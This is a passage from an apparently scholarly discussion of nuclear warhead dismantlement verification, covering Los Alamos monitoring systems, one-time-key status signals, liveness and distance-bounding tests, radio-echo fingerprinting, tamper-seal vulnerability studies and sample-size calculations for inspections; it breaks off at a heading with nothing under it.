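*A Proposed Approach for Monitoring Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Gerdes, Johnston and Doyle, 2001) describes two monitoring systems that Los Alamos National Laboratory built in the late 1990s, one for dismantlement and one for storage. The dismantlement system ran at the Nevada Test Site in spring 1999 and at the Pantex plant that November. The storage system ran only at Pantex. The components of both systems passed a safety review for use around nuclear explosives.

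In the dismantlement system, inspectors sit in a control room outside the plant. Each container carries a seal, an infrared tag that flashes a serial number, and a small camera pointed at the seal. The camera has its own infrared lamp and a filter that blocks ordinary room light, so a passing shadow does not look like tampering. The camera shows only the seal, its bar code and a small patch of the container, not the plant around it.

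A fixed station outside each disassembly cell has two cameras and two receivers that read the infrared tags from about 4 to 7 metres away. Staff also wheel a camera up to the container whenever they attach or remove a seal, so the inspectors get a close view. The process for one warhead runs as follows:

1. Inspectors search the cell. The station outside is already recording, so its video shows them going in.
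2. After a radiation measurement, host staff attach the seal, tag and camera. If the inspectors dislike what they see, they can make the staff do it again.
3. A forklift takes the container to the cell. Software in the control room raises an alert if the container arrives late or the picture of its seal changes.
4. Outside the cell, the station reads the tag. Staff cut off the seal in front of the cameras and remove the transmitting equipment.
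5. The doors close, and no video comes from inside while technicians take the warhead apart.
6. Containers come out, and the host declares which ones hold treaty items. Staff attach new seals, tags and cameras to those. Inspectors can ask for radiation checks on a limited number of the others.
7. When the batch is finished, inspectors search the cell again. The host can then switch off the station and use the cell for other work.

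The time limit in step 3 matters because a delay could give the host time to swap the warhead. The software also keeps an inventory and stores only video that contains movement, so inspectors have less to review.

The cameras add nothing inside the cell, where inspectors still depend on searches and on accounting for everything that leaves. The Pantex version lacked the radiation counters that the Nevada version had outside the door, so a host could have declared a container of plutonium to be non-nuclear scrap. Only a radiation check of that container would have exposed the lie. Portal monitors like those in the NuDiVe exercise would close this gap.

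Gerdes and colleagues thought that filming a seal continuously might make it much harder to attack, but they had not tested this thoroughly. They used commercial seals that were not designed for close-up filming. They also wanted to try both systems under conditions closer to those in Russian plants, where distances and buildings might be quite different. They had not finished work on the handover between the dismantlement and storage systems, when one set of equipment comes off a container and another goes on.

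### Magnets in a closed bunker

The storage system has to work in a locked bunker for long periods, so only tags and seals without batteries go on the containers. A blanket covers each container, with a radio tag and two to eight strong magnets sewn in at random angles. A magnetometer elsewhere in the bunker measures the combined magnetic field. If someone lifts a blanket or moves a container, the magnets shift and the field changes.

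The magnetometer can detect changes of one nanotesla, roughly a fifty-thousandth of the Earth's field. Gerdes and colleagues report that it can readily detect a magnet turning by 0.1 degrees or moving a few millimetres, and that its range is about 20 metres, depending on the magnets. It probably cannot detect such small movements at that range, because a magnet's field falls with the cube of distance. The signal from a container 20 metres away is a thousandth of what it would be at 2 metres. A large bunker might need several magnetometers to detect small movements throughout.

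The other sensors would make it harder for someone to avoid detection by keeping the magnetic field steady while removing a container. A low-light camera monitors the scene for changes, and a receiver checks that each radio tag still transmits its serial number when queried. Staff scan the bar code on every seal when a container enters or leaves. A notebook computer inside the bunker analyses all these readings and stores the details of anything unusual. When the bunker opens, the inspectors immediately take possession of the computer and can examine its records. Until then, the computer can send the control room one byte a second, a number from 0 to 255.

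### Why silence is the alarm

An ordinary burglar alarm sends a message only when it detects an intruder. If the intruder blocks that message, the guards can't distinguish the break-in from a quiet night. Headquarters could regularly query the alarm to check its status, but that requires sending signals into the host's weapon store, which the host may not allow.

The Los Alamos computer instead sends an "All OK" signal as long as its sensors detect nothing wrong. Johnston and colleagues compare this to a medieval town crier, whose silence at the expected hour meant trouble. If someone cuts the power, jams the radio or smashes the computer, the signal stops, and the inspectors have to treat the silence as an intrusion.

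The host could try to fake the "All OK" signal, so its value changes every second. Before the bunker closes, the inspectors load a long list of random bytes into the computer and keep a copy. Each second, the computer sends the next byte and the inspectors' receiver checks it against their copy. Each byte is used only once, so replaying old signals doesn't help the host. Cryptographers call such a list a one-time key. A host who guesses has a 1 in 256 chance of getting each byte right and has to guess again every second.

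If a sensor detects something, the computer jumps to a different place in the list. It goes on transmitting, but the bytes no longer match the inspectors' copy. The key for a whole year is small:

$$1\ \text{byte/s} \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365\ \text{s} = 31{,}536{,}000\ \text{bytes} \approx 31.5\ \text{MB}$$

A one-time key is mathematically unbreakable if it is random, secret and never reused. Secrecy is the difficult part, because the key sits in the host's bunker on a computer the host supplied. An intruder who trips a sensor has about one second to reach the computer, find the key, block the real signal and start sending a false one, which seems nearly impossible. It would be much easier for the host to hide a program on the computer beforehand that copies the key as the inspectors load it. But the host would risk getting caught, because inspectors can choose at random which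 of several computers to use and take another home to examine. Gerdes and colleagues acknowledge that the key raises many unanswered questions about procedure, software and vulnerability.

Johnston and colleagues later tested a rough version in an old delivery truck carrying an empty plutonium-core container. It used two notebook computers and several sensors made for school science classes, and it erased the key when it detected an intruder. The equipment in the truck cost $3,400. The team monitored the truck for 168 hours while it was parked and for about three hours on public roads. One of the 616,322 "All OK" signals failed to arrive. The sensors detected all 16 test intrusions and raised no false alarms.

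The intrusions were easy to detect, since in each one a person climbed into the cargo area through a door or from the driver's compartment. Nobody tried to cut through the floor or fool the sensors. The radio also reached only 50 metres, so an escort car carrying the receiver had to follow the truck.

One lost signal is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held, a bunker would lose about 50 signals a year, and 100 bunkers would lose about 14 a day. Inspectors could not treat each loss as a theft. They could ignore gaps too short for any plausible attack, or reduce the losses by sending each byte many times within its second or over two channels.

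As with the Time Trap seal, a dead battery looks the same as an intrusion. The sensor readings stored in the bunker may later help explain why the signal stopped, but Johnston and colleagues warn that inspectors cannot fully trust these readings because an intruder may have altered them.

### Testing that a feed is live

Video from outside a cell is worthless if the host is playing an old recording. Gerdes and colleagues would let inspectors stop work without warning and ask an employee to do something unpredictable on camera, such as wave with the left hand, hold up a particular card or shine a torch on the scene. Inspectors could also ask staff to turn the movable camera, because a moving view is harder to fake than a fixed one. The treaty would have to limit how often inspectors made these requests, since each one interrupts the work.

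Other sensors need their own tests. For the infrared receivers, inspectors could leave a box of tags whose serial numbers only they know. Staff would hold one up on request, and the correct number should appear in the control room. The host could keep the tags afterwards to check them for spying equipment. Inspectors can test the magnetometer in a sealed bunker from outside, by bringing a magnet within 10 metres of the wall. The magnetometer should register the magnet, and the "All OK" signal should shift. The host does not know the magnet's strength or direction in advance, so it cannot prepare a false reading.

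In 2001 Gerdes and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to merge live and recorded video convincingly in real time, because the shadows, lighting and edges would not match. They limited this judgement to the technology of the day, and it no longer holds. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, treat real-time synthetic video as a significant threat to remote inspections. They still recommend unscripted requests, but suggest adding cameras that film one another and carry cryptographic identity certificates. They also suggest borrowing the laser curtain from nuclear safeguards, in which scanners monitor the space around an item for movement. A host would then have to fake both the video and the laser readings, and make them match.

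Gerdes and colleagues propose asking staff to spray a small spot of paint on a wall, floor or container while the cameras run. Inspectors who enter soon afterwards can confirm that the paint is fresh and compare its fuzzy edges, which are hard to reproduce, with the video. Chipping the concrete with a chisel would be better, because the host would have to reproduce a three-dimensional shape.

Synthetic video weakens this test too, though less. An employee could really spray the wall while software erased a second container from the same video. The matching paint would prove that someone painted that wall at that time, but not that the rest of the video was real, so inspectors would do better to have the employee mark the container they care about.

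### Timing how far away a signal is

A live feed could still come from the wrong place. The host might build a copy of the corridor elsewhere and run an honest-looking operation there. Inspectors can limit how far away the copy could be by sending an unpredictable signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance to whatever replied is at most:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{signal speed} \times \text{round-trip time}}{2}$$

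If the reply takes 20 microseconds, the limit is 3 kilometres (300,000 km/s × 0.00002 s / 2). Signals in a cable travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which would lower the limit to 2 kilometres. Inspectors should still use the speed of light, because the host could secretly replace the cable with a radio link.

In the Pantex version, the inspectors sent a video they had chosen to a small screen beside the cell camera. A mirror put the screen in a corner of the camera's view, so the inspectors could see their video come back and time the delay. A lamp that they switched on at random moments would let them time it more precisely. The control room had to be close to the plant, because a long delay would be consistent with the camera being almost anywhere.

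Inspectors have to time changes within a video frame rather than count frames, because a single frame lasts about 33 milliseconds, long enough for light to travel to a place 5,000 kilometres away and back. In *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (2005), a paper on contactless cards, Hancke and Kuhn explain that ordinary communication software makes arrival times too imprecise, so the timing has to happen in the radio hardware.

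Part of the delay is the equipment's processing time, which Hancke and Kuhn subtract before calculating the distance. If equipment accounts for 15 of the 20 microseconds, the limit falls from 3 kilometres to 750 metres. But a host could secretly install equipment that needs only 1 microsecond, and the reply could then come from 2.85 kilometres away. Inspectors who don't trust the hardware should count the whole delay as travel time.

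The reply also has to depend on the question, or the host could send it early. In Hancke and Kuhn's design, the verifier sends random bits one at a time, and each bit selects which of two secret answers the card returns. An attacker who asks the card for answers in advance has a three-in-four chance of answering each bit correctly. The chance of answering 80 bits correctly is about 1 in 10 billion.

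That design fails if the card's owner puts an accomplice closer to the verifier. A host could do much the same by placing the small screen and a camera near the control room, then pasting the live corner into a video from somewhere else, so that the timing would be correct only for the corner. A copy of the corridor inside the 3-kilometre limit would also pass the timing check, so inspectors need the physical marks as well.

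### Recognising a room by its radio echoes

*Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2023) describes a method that combines the sensor and the live test. Radio waves in a closed room bounce off the walls and everything inside, so the signal that reaches a receiver depends on where each object stands. The method uses these echoes as a fingerprint of the room. It includes movable mirrors that change the fingerprint, because a host could otherwise record it once and keep replaying it.

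The experiment used a steel storage container about 6 metres long and 2 metres wide, with empty drums standing in for warheads. Two antennas sat among 20 small aluminium mirrors, each on a motor with 200 positions. For each arrangement of the mirrors, the equipment measured how much signal passed from one antenna to the other at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz. Each measurement took about 0.4 seconds.

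The method uses the challenge and response that Forden proposed for circuits in warheads, but the inputs are arrangements of mirrors. Inspectors would visit once to install the equipment, record the responses to a secret list of random arrangements and seal the room. After that, they would send the host one arrangement at a time, perhaps every minute, and the host would have to reply within a short deadline. Inspectors would use each arrangement only once. They could also send arrangements they never measured, because the host cannot tell which answers they can check.

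The initial visit does not have to be very long. Asking one checkable question a minute for a year requires 525,600 recorded responses, which would take about 58 hours to collect. If nine out of ten questions were decoys, six hours would be enough.

Over four weeks, repeated responses from the same arrangement stayed far more alike than those from different arrangements, despite changes in temperature and humidity. Moving a drum by about 1 millimetre changed the response by more than three standard deviations of its normal variation, and moving it 7.5 millimetres had as much effect as removing it. A host would have to put everything back almost exactly before the next measurement to swap a warhead unnoticed.

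The host could also try to predict the answers. Recording them all would take about 15 billion years, because there are about 10<sup>18</sup> distinct arrangements even if small turns of a mirror are not counted. Simulating the room would mean solving for about a trillion unknowns within seconds, roughly a thousand times more than in the largest such simulations the team knew of.

Machine learning is the more serious threat. Tobisch and colleagues trained neural networks on up to 1.28 million measured responses and could not fool the system when it used 16 or 20 mirrors. But they estimate that 11 million responses would be enough to fool the 20-mirror system, and a host could collect that many in about eight weeks of continuous measurement. Warheads may stay in storage for years, and a host could collect nearly 80 million responses in one year.

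More mirrors would make the attack harder. The team estimates that an attacker would need about 3 million responses to defeat 16 mirrors, and nearly four times as many to defeat 20. If that trend continued, 40 mirrors would require around 600 million responses, which would take nearly eight years to measure. This is a long extrapolation from two estimates, and better learning methods would shorten the attack. Inspectors could also return from time to time, rearrange the room and start a new list.

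The system needs no secure camera or trusted sensor, which is a considerable advantage in a building the host controls. It suits a bunker that nobody has to enter, because any legitimate visit would change the echoes and require a new list. The experiment did not involve real warheads, and a host would have to approve the transmitter for use near high explosive.

Related work by an overlapping group protects something much smaller, a computer case. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) proposed using echoes inside the case to detect an inserted probe. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) added a panel of 64 reflectors that switch electronically, with no motors. An attacker who knew the echoes in advance might transmit a signal to cancel out the probe's effect, but would also need to know the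 panel's current setting.

The team pushed a needle 0.3 millimetres thick into a desktop computer at 250 points. Using a signal 7 gigahertz wide, the equipment detected every insertion. Such a wide signal may break radio regulations, so the team also tried one only 20 megahertz wide. With the panel in a fixed setting, the equipment then missed 77% of the insertions. In another test of 50 random settings at the same frequency, it missed between 36% and 70%, depending on the setting. At this scale, inspectors would most naturally use the method to protect their own equipment cabinets.

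## How easily seals and tags have been defeated, and what improves them

Almost every custody measure depends on a seal, whether on the warhead's container, a hatch in the cell wall or the cabinet that protects the inspectors' camera. Much of the public evidence on how well seals resist cheating comes from the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which Roger Johnston led from 1992. His team defeated every seal it studied, usually in minutes. The importance of that result for a warhead treaty depends on what the team counted as defeating a seal.

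### The Los Alamos tests

The study grew over more than a decade. An early paper, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, covered 79 designs. The total reached 120 by 2001 and 244 by 2006, when Johnston (2006) summarised the results in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*. The team had also examined about 200 more designs in less detail, with similar results.

Johnston counts a seal as defeated if someone removes it and then puts back the original or a copy without detection. Tearing a seal off does not count, because the inspector will notice that it is missing. Johnston's team also required that one practised person do this alone with low-tech tools, and that the result reliably fool the field inspection that the seal's users actually carried out. If the team knew of no users, it followed the manufacturer's instructions for inspection, and if there were no instructions,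 it made up a procedure it considered typical.

| Fastest attack on each of the 244 seals | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry it out | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 9 cents | 62 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

The means are higher because a few seals took far more time or money than the rest. The time to devise an attack also excludes practice, which often took much longer. *Tamper-Indicating Seals for Nuclear Disarmament and Hazardous Waste Management* (Johnston, 2001) defines a practised attacker as someone who has recently completed at least eight full attempts, and the hardest attacks could take more than 50.

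Price barely predicted how secure a seal was. The most expensive seals cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but price accounted for only about 1% of the variation in defeat time (a linear correlation of 0.10). On average, each extra dollar added 0.3 seconds to the defeat time. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) suggests that the electronic seals did no better because they have more parts to attack and because inspectors trust the electronic reader even when the seal itself is obviously damaged.

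Half of the 244 designs guard things that users consider critical, and 46 were in use somewhere for nuclear safeguards. Johnston estimates that more than 5,000 types of seal exist and gives no rule for how his team chose these, so the averages may not hold for seals in general. The choice of sample is less likely to explain why all 46 safeguards seals failed. As of 2001, seals in nuclear use took just under 8 minutes to defeat on average, compared with just under 5 minutes for the whole group.

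A defeat time also reflects only the best attack that one team has found so far. Johnston and Garcia point out in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that testers never know when they have found the best possible attack.

The study's weakest part is its evidence that the attacks worked. The team developed 393 attacks on the 244 seals, but inspectors rarely got a proper chance to detect them.

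| Basis for counting the attack as successful | Share of attacks |
|---|---|
| Inspectors or users missed it in a blind or double-blind test | 7% |
| They missed it in a more informal test | 7% |
| They watched a demonstration and agreed that it would work | 22% |
| They heard a briefing and were convinced | 30% |
| The team relied on its own judgement, with no user available | 34% |

So only 14% of the attacks were confirmed by people who examined the attacked seals and missed the tampering. The users who conceded after a demonstration or briefing had good reason to defend their seals, so their agreement carries some weight, but nobody measured how often they would have caught the attack. According to Johnston and Garcia, sponsors of such studies are rarely willing to pay for blind tests. The blind tests that are done may overstate how well inspectors detect tampering, since managers tend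 to send their best people, who know they are looking for it.

A small experiment suggests that expertise alone doesn't help much in detecting tampering. At a conference on seals, Johnston's group showed food and drug packages to 72 tamper-detection specialists and asked which ones had been opened. The specialists did no better than guessing, although an undergraduate had done the tampering quickly with ordinary materials.

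### What has changed since 2006

These numbers are 20 years old. Since then the IAEA has begun to replace its metal cap seal. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) describes this task as balancing cost, security and usability. In 2020 the agency published about 40 requirements for a new loop seal, including an identity that nobody can reproduce and a body that shows tampering. White and colleagues say that commercial seals do not meet the agency's requirements.

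White and colleagues also treat a seal's age as a weakness, because a seal that stays on a container for years gives an adversary time to plan. They recommend replacing individual seals periodically. The same argument applies to designs, because anyone who finds a flaw in a design can exploit it for as long as the design stays in service, which may be decades.

The agency's new field-verifiable seal should be harder to counterfeit, but the Los Alamos study ended long before the seal existed, so its results can't be used to judge how well the seal would resist attack. To find out, its users would need a test in which people try to defeat the seal together with its camera, stored images and the procedure for using them.

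### What each kind of attack might leave behind

Johnston's team listed at least 105 general ways to defeat a seal. For an inspector, the main difference among them is the evidence they leave, and some leave none on the seal itself.

**Counterfeiting** replaces the seal with a copy. The copy may differ from the original in its random features, dimensions or materials, or may look too new for a seal that has spent two years in storage. Most inspectors have no genuine seal to compare with the suspect one, and Johnston considers this one of the easiest faults to fix. When his group tested volunteers on forged impressions of clay seals like those of ancient Mesopotamia, the volunteers were wrong nearly a third of the time. The forgeries were on average 7.5% or 9.5% smaller than the genuine impressions, depending on the material, so a side-by-side comparison or a ruler could have exposed many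 of them. Users should also control their discarded seals, because forgers can use the parts.

**Reopening and repair** keeps the original seal, so its serial number and random pattern may still be correct. The evidence is more likely to be small marks, residues or signs of strain, often on the inside, where an inspector who checks only the outside may miss them. This is a good reason to take some seals apart after use. It also helps inspectors to have handled attacked and repaired seals of the same design.

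**Transfer** means moving a genuine tag or seal to another object. The tag can still pass every identity test, so the evidence of transfer is in how it sits on the new surface. Inspectors can photograph the tag together with the surrounding metal, then check that both match the photograph. Johnston and colleagues found that radio tags and contact memory buttons are easy to transfer.

**Bypassing the closure** means getting in without touching the seal. Examining the seal more closely is then useless, even in a laboratory, because the evidence will be on the hinges, the latch or the walls. The covers over the storage shafts at Mayak had this weakness. Inspectors need to check that the lid is fully shut before they seal it, then try to move it afterwards. The walls need one of the enclosures or scans described earlier.

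**Interference with readers or records** may leave no evidence on the container, but inspectors may find a mismatch between two records that should agree, such as the seal number in the host's log and the one in their own photograph. They therefore need a copy that the host cannot access, and should examine the seal before looking at the reader's result. They can also test the reader on a seal known to be bad. Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007), in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, argue that seals and standard encryption do not protect monitoring data well enough against physical and electronic attacks, and propose a cipher based on one-time keys.

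**Insider help** can make any of these attacks harder to detect. Someone at the factory might supply a true duplicate, or someone in the inspectorate might alter the reference file. The physical evidence may then look perfect, so investigators would have to check who had access and whether the counts of unused seals add up. It helps if nobody both issues the seals and verifies them. Johnston has repeatedly criticised the IAEA, most recently in 2014, for doing little to check its inspectors' backgrounds. A corrupt inspector would probably be more useful to a cheat than a corrupt technician, though host staff get most of the suspicion in arms control.

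Johnston estimated that 60% of his team's attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures and another 27% had feasible ones that were harder or more expensive, leaving 13% with no practical countermeasure. Most of the simple countermeasures change how people install and inspect the seal without redesigning it. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, complain that users almost never adopt them. Johnston and Garcia say that a worried security manager will often ask whether a simple countermeasure exists, relax on hearing that one does, and never use it. A change can also introduce a new weakness, so someone needs to attack the changed version too.

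Johnston and Garcia say that a good vulnerability assessment takes dozens or hundreds of sample seals, but clients have often given the team only one and asked for it back undamaged. Clients also tend to commission the test once the seal is in production, when it is usually too late to change the design.

### Are seals "security theater"?

The security writer Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Johnston and Warner, in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, apply it to most seal programmes, including nuclear ones. They criticise poor designs, inadequate procedures and inspectors' lack of hands-on training. They admit that security theater can be useful, because even an unconvincing seal may give inspectors an excuse to enter a weapons plant, where they can look around and talk to people.

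Johnston and Warner also list 25 warning signs, such as strong pride in a technology and a lack of hostile testing. By their count, a typical nuclear seal programme shows 16 of them, while the rule that two people must be present for sensitive work shows six. They wrote the list and did the scoring themselves, and they accept that some effective measures share these traits, so the attack tests are much better evidence.

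Johnston (2014), in the *Physics Today* letter *Challenges in national nuclear security need specific, viable solutions*, wrote that he had seen no evidence that current tags and seals were useful beyond security theater, and that they could not withstand resourceful hobbyists, let alone a nuclear state. He was responding to an article by Pierce Corden and David Hafemeister, two physicists who had spent much of their careers on arms control. In a reply under the same title, Corden and Hafemeister (2014) agreed that tags and seals cannot stand alone and need more research, but argued, without giving test results, that multiple signatures make them more robust.

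The best support for their side comes from Johnston's own team. Johnston and Garcia sorted 289 defeats of 198 seal designs by how thorough an inspection each would survive. Some would fool only the usual check, while others would also survive an unusually careful look at the outside, or an examination of the inside after the seal was opened. The team could think of no technique, however advanced, that would reveal about 15% of the attacks, so the other 85% should be detectable by some known method. The 43-second median is for defeats that fool a field inspection, and a laboratory examination might still detect them.

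It is less certain that the laboratory would catch the cheat. It would have to use the right technique, and its staff can spend only about 12 minutes on each metal cap seal, which is too little time to run every forensic test. The result also arrives late, but this may not weaken deterrence much, because the host has to decide whether to cheat without knowing what the laboratory will find.

Training plausibly helps inspectors detect tampering, but its effect has been poorly measured. Johnston says inspectors need to understand the weaknesses of the particular seal, study attacked samples and practise, and that few users will pay for this even in high-security work. He gives no figures for how much training raises detection. The volunteers in the clay-seal experiment, who had no instruction, missed forgeries and also called far too many genuine impressions fake. Training would therefore have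 to include plenty of worn but genuine seals.

*Security Seals on Voting Machines* (Appel, 2011), a case study of New Jersey's elections, reached similar conclusions. Appel, a computer scientist, found that seals, as typically made and used, are usually easy to defeat, and that a seal's value depends on the procedure around it. In *Why seals can't secure elections* (Appel, 2011), he argues that witnesses from the public and the political parties must be able to train on the actual seals in use, and doubts that this is practical. Such training looks much more practical for a treaty, which would need only a small corps of professional inspectors.

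Johnston and Warner list reliance on layers of security as one of their warning signs, and object to adding new technology without fixing the weaknesses of the old. Extra layers help to the extent that they fail independently. If a host can beat a seal nine times in ten and an independent scan of the container half the time, it beats both 45% of the time. But if inspectors keep the reference data for the seal and the scan on one computer, a host that gets into that computer may defeat both at once, and the second layer then adds very little.

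Johnston's charge seems right about seals that inspectors only glance at in a hurry, which are probably most seals in use, but it goes too far about what seals can do. Johnston himself wrote in 2006 that they can be "quite effective if used correctly". That is hard to reconcile with his letter unless he thinks hardly anyone uses them correctly, as he may well do.

### What this means for a warhead treaty

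A host could mount stronger attacks than the ones in these tests. Johnston's attackers worked alone with a few dollars' worth of tools, while a state could have a national laboratory work on defeating a seal for years. Johnston also notes that both sides of a dismantlement treaty would need to know in detail how the seals work, so a good seal has to remain secure against an adversary who knows its design.

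The speed of an attack matters mainly when the host has little time, as on a timed forklift journey with a camera pointed at the seal. A host with sole access to a bunker for six months can carry out a two-hour attack as easily as a 43-second one. None of the published defeat times come from attacks made in front of a live camera.

The standard of success also suits a thief better than a government. In the 2001 paper, attackers counted as practised if they could make three attempts in a row and at least two would very probably escape detection. An attack could therefore qualify even if it failed one time in three. Suppose a host has to beat ten seals, one for each warhead it wants to keep, and each attempt independently has a two-in-three chance:

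$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 1.7\%$$

If a state had a 95% chance of defeating each seal, its chance of defeating all ten would be about 60%. A state would presumably practise until it did much better than two in three, and its failures might not be independent, since a method that fools the inspectors once may fool them every time. Still, a success rate good enough for a cargo thief could be far too low for a state that stands to lose a treaty.

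The team also did not test a complete regime. Defeating a container's seal only lets the host open the container. To swap the warhead, the host would also have to get past the cameras and the bunker's seal, and have a substitute that passed the next radiation measurement. Johnston and Garcia acknowledge that users rarely rely on seals alone and that the interactions between layers are extraordinarily hard to analyse. The 244 results show that a treaty should not rely on a quick check that seals look intact, but they don't measure how likely a host would be to get away with diverting a warhead.

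### Trusting equipment that the host supplies

All of this assumes that the seal was sound when it was attached. Gerdes and colleagues expect both the United States and Russia to insist that the host, or the two sides jointly, supply any equipment used near warheads, because of safety reviews and fear of hidden spying devices. The host could then tamper with a seal before the inspectors see it.

The first proposed remedy is for the two sides to develop the equipment together, or at least to exchange specifications and visit each other's plants to see it working. Inspectors might also take some components home to study. For their demonstrations, Gerdes and colleagues chose commercial tags and seals that American nuclear sites did not use. Russia could then be more confident that the Americans did not have a decades-long head start in finding the flaws, and the Americans could share the equipment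 without compromising security at their own sites. Inspectors would also take part in a trial of the installed equipment before dismantlement begins.

Joint work should expose flaws in the design, but the host might still tamper with individual copies. To guard against this, Gerdes and colleagues propose a procedure they call "choose or keep". The host brings several identical seals. The inspectors pick one to go on the container and keep one or more of the others to take apart at home.

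Suppose the host brings $m$ seals, of which it has doctored $d$. The inspectors choose one at random for use and $k$ others for examination, and the examination finds every doctored seal. The host succeeds only if the seal in use is doctored and all the examined ones are clean:

$$P = \frac{d}{m} \times \frac{\binom{m-d}{k}}{\binom{m-1}{k}}$$

The first factor is the chance that the inspectors put a doctored seal on the container. The second is the chance that the $k$ they examine, out of the $m-1$ remaining, all come from the $m-d$ clean ones. Doctoring more seals raises the first factor and lowers the second, so the host has to find the best compromise. With ten seals, it works out as follows:

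| Seals examined | Best number to doctor | Host's chance of success | Chance that inspectors catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 28% | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 17.5% | 53% |
| 3 | 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 90% |

In the remaining cases, the inspectors neither use nor examine a doctored seal, so the attempt fails but goes undetected. The host's chance of success never falls below 10%, however many seals the inspectors examine, because a host that doctors only one of the ten has a one-in-ten chance that they choose it for the container. Examining more seals does make it much more likely that a failed attempt is discovered.

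This matters more than it first appears, because a host with 100 warheads to dismantle gets 100 tries. If the host doctors one seal in every batch, the inspectors may neither use nor examine the doctored seal in most batches. Eventually, though, it will be among the $k+1$ seals they use or examine, and it is equally likely to be any of them. A patient host therefore has a $1/(k+1)$ chance of getting a doctored seal into use before the inspectors catch one, whatever the batch size. That chance is 50% if they examine one seal per batch and 25% if they examine three. The 13% in the table is the host's chance on a single try.

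Inspectors can close most of this gap by keeping the used parts. If they also take home the seal that was on the container, the same perfect examination will show whether it was doctored. They will only find out afterwards, but the host can no longer hope that the evidence will disappear. Gerdes and colleagues expect a treaty to limit how often inspectors may use either procedure, especially for expensive equipment, so cheap passive seals are much easier to check this way than cameras or computers.

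For the random choice to work, the host has to hand over the whole batch of seals before the inspectors choose, and the inspectors have to keep the chosen seal in sight until it is on the container. Otherwise a technician could swap it for a doctored one.

The weak point is the assumption that the laboratory recognises every doctored seal it examines. If it recognises each one only half the time, the host's best chance with three examined out of ten rises from 13% to about 23%. Even half may be optimistic for complicated electronics. Johnston and Warner doubt that anyone can make an information barrier believable to inspectors if the host builds and operates it. Random selection also doesn't help against a design weakness that both sides overlooked, because every seal in the batch would have it and the inspectors would have no sound seal for comparison.

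## Judging samples, alarms and gaps in the record

A store of 200 warhead containers has at least 200 seals, and inspectors on a short visit may have time to examine only some of them properly. They have to decide how many to check and what to conclude when a seal looks wrong. Even a host that has never opened a container will end up with a few damaged seals.

### How many containers to check

Suppose the host has secretly opened $D$ of the $N$ containers in a store, and inspectors choose $n$ containers at random. They could draw $\binom{N}{n}$ different samples, all equally likely, and $\binom{N-D}{n}$ of those contain only untouched containers. The ratio is the chance of missing every opened container, so the chance of finding at least one is:

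$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{N-D}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

If the host has opened only one container, this reduces to $n/N$. To have a 95% chance of finding one opened container among 200, inspectors have to check 190. If the host has opened four, 105 checks are enough. The inspectors then miss all four only if every one of them is among the 95 containers left unchecked:

$$\frac{95\times94\times93\times92}{200\times199\times198\times197}\approx 4.9\%$$

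In practice, planners usually start with the chance of failure they can accept, $b$, and work backwards to the number of checks. The exact formula is awkward to rearrange, so safeguards specialists use an approximation. Any one opened container escapes the sample with probability $1-n/N$. If the $D$ escapes are treated as independent, the chance that all of them happen is $(1-n/N)^D$. Setting this equal to $b$ gives:

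$$n = N\left(1-b^{1/D}\right)$$

For $b=0.05$ and $D=4$, the fourth root of 0.05 is 0.473, and 200 × 0.527 is about 105.

| Containers opened, out of 200 | Checks by the approximation | Checks by the exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 190 |
| 2 | 155.3 | 155 |
| 4 | 105.4 | 105 |
| 10 | 51.8 | 51 |
| 20 | 27.8 | 27 |

This approximation never gives too few checks if inspectors round up, but others can. Darby, in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits For Reliability*, found that one Sandia technique underestimated how many nuclear weapons to test, and that the error mattered when the stockpile was small. Wendelberger (2022), in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, found that the approximations used by auditors of nuclear material can give numbers that are too high or too low. A computer can solve the exact formula for 200 containers instantly, so a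 warhead treaty has little reason to rely on an approximation.

Choosing $D$ is harder than doing the arithmetic. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain that the IAEA wants to find at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a "significant quantity", roughly the material needed for a bomb. For plutonium, that is 8 kilograms. If each drum in a civil store holds 2 kilograms, a state would have to empty four drums to get that much, so inspectors can plan for $D=4$ and check about half the store.

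Each warhead container holds a whole weapon, so a host needs to open only one to divert a weapon. Planning for $D=1$ means checking nearly everything, which removes most of the saving from sampling. Negotiators could decide that one missing warhead would not matter much to a state with 1,500. If they planned to detect the loss of 15, about 270 checks would be enough. But that is a political judgement about how much cheating the other side can tolerate, and a smaller nuclear power might well object to it.

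If a host has opened four of 200 containers and inspectors check 105, the host has only a 5% chance of passing the inspection. If the inspectors find nothing, that doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the host has opened fewer than four.

Repeated visits raise the chance that inspectors will check a container that has been opened. If they check a fresh random sample of 20 out of 200 containers every quarter, they have a 10% chance of picking a particular opened container on any one visit, and a chance of $1-0.9^{12}$, or 72%, of picking it at least once over three years. This assumes that the container stays in the store and that the evidence on it lasts, but a warhead on its way to dismantlement may be gone within months. It also assumes that the host can't predict the choice. Inspectors should draw the container numbers only once the host can no longer change anything, as when they choose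 among seals before installation, and then go straight to the containers.

### Checks that can miss

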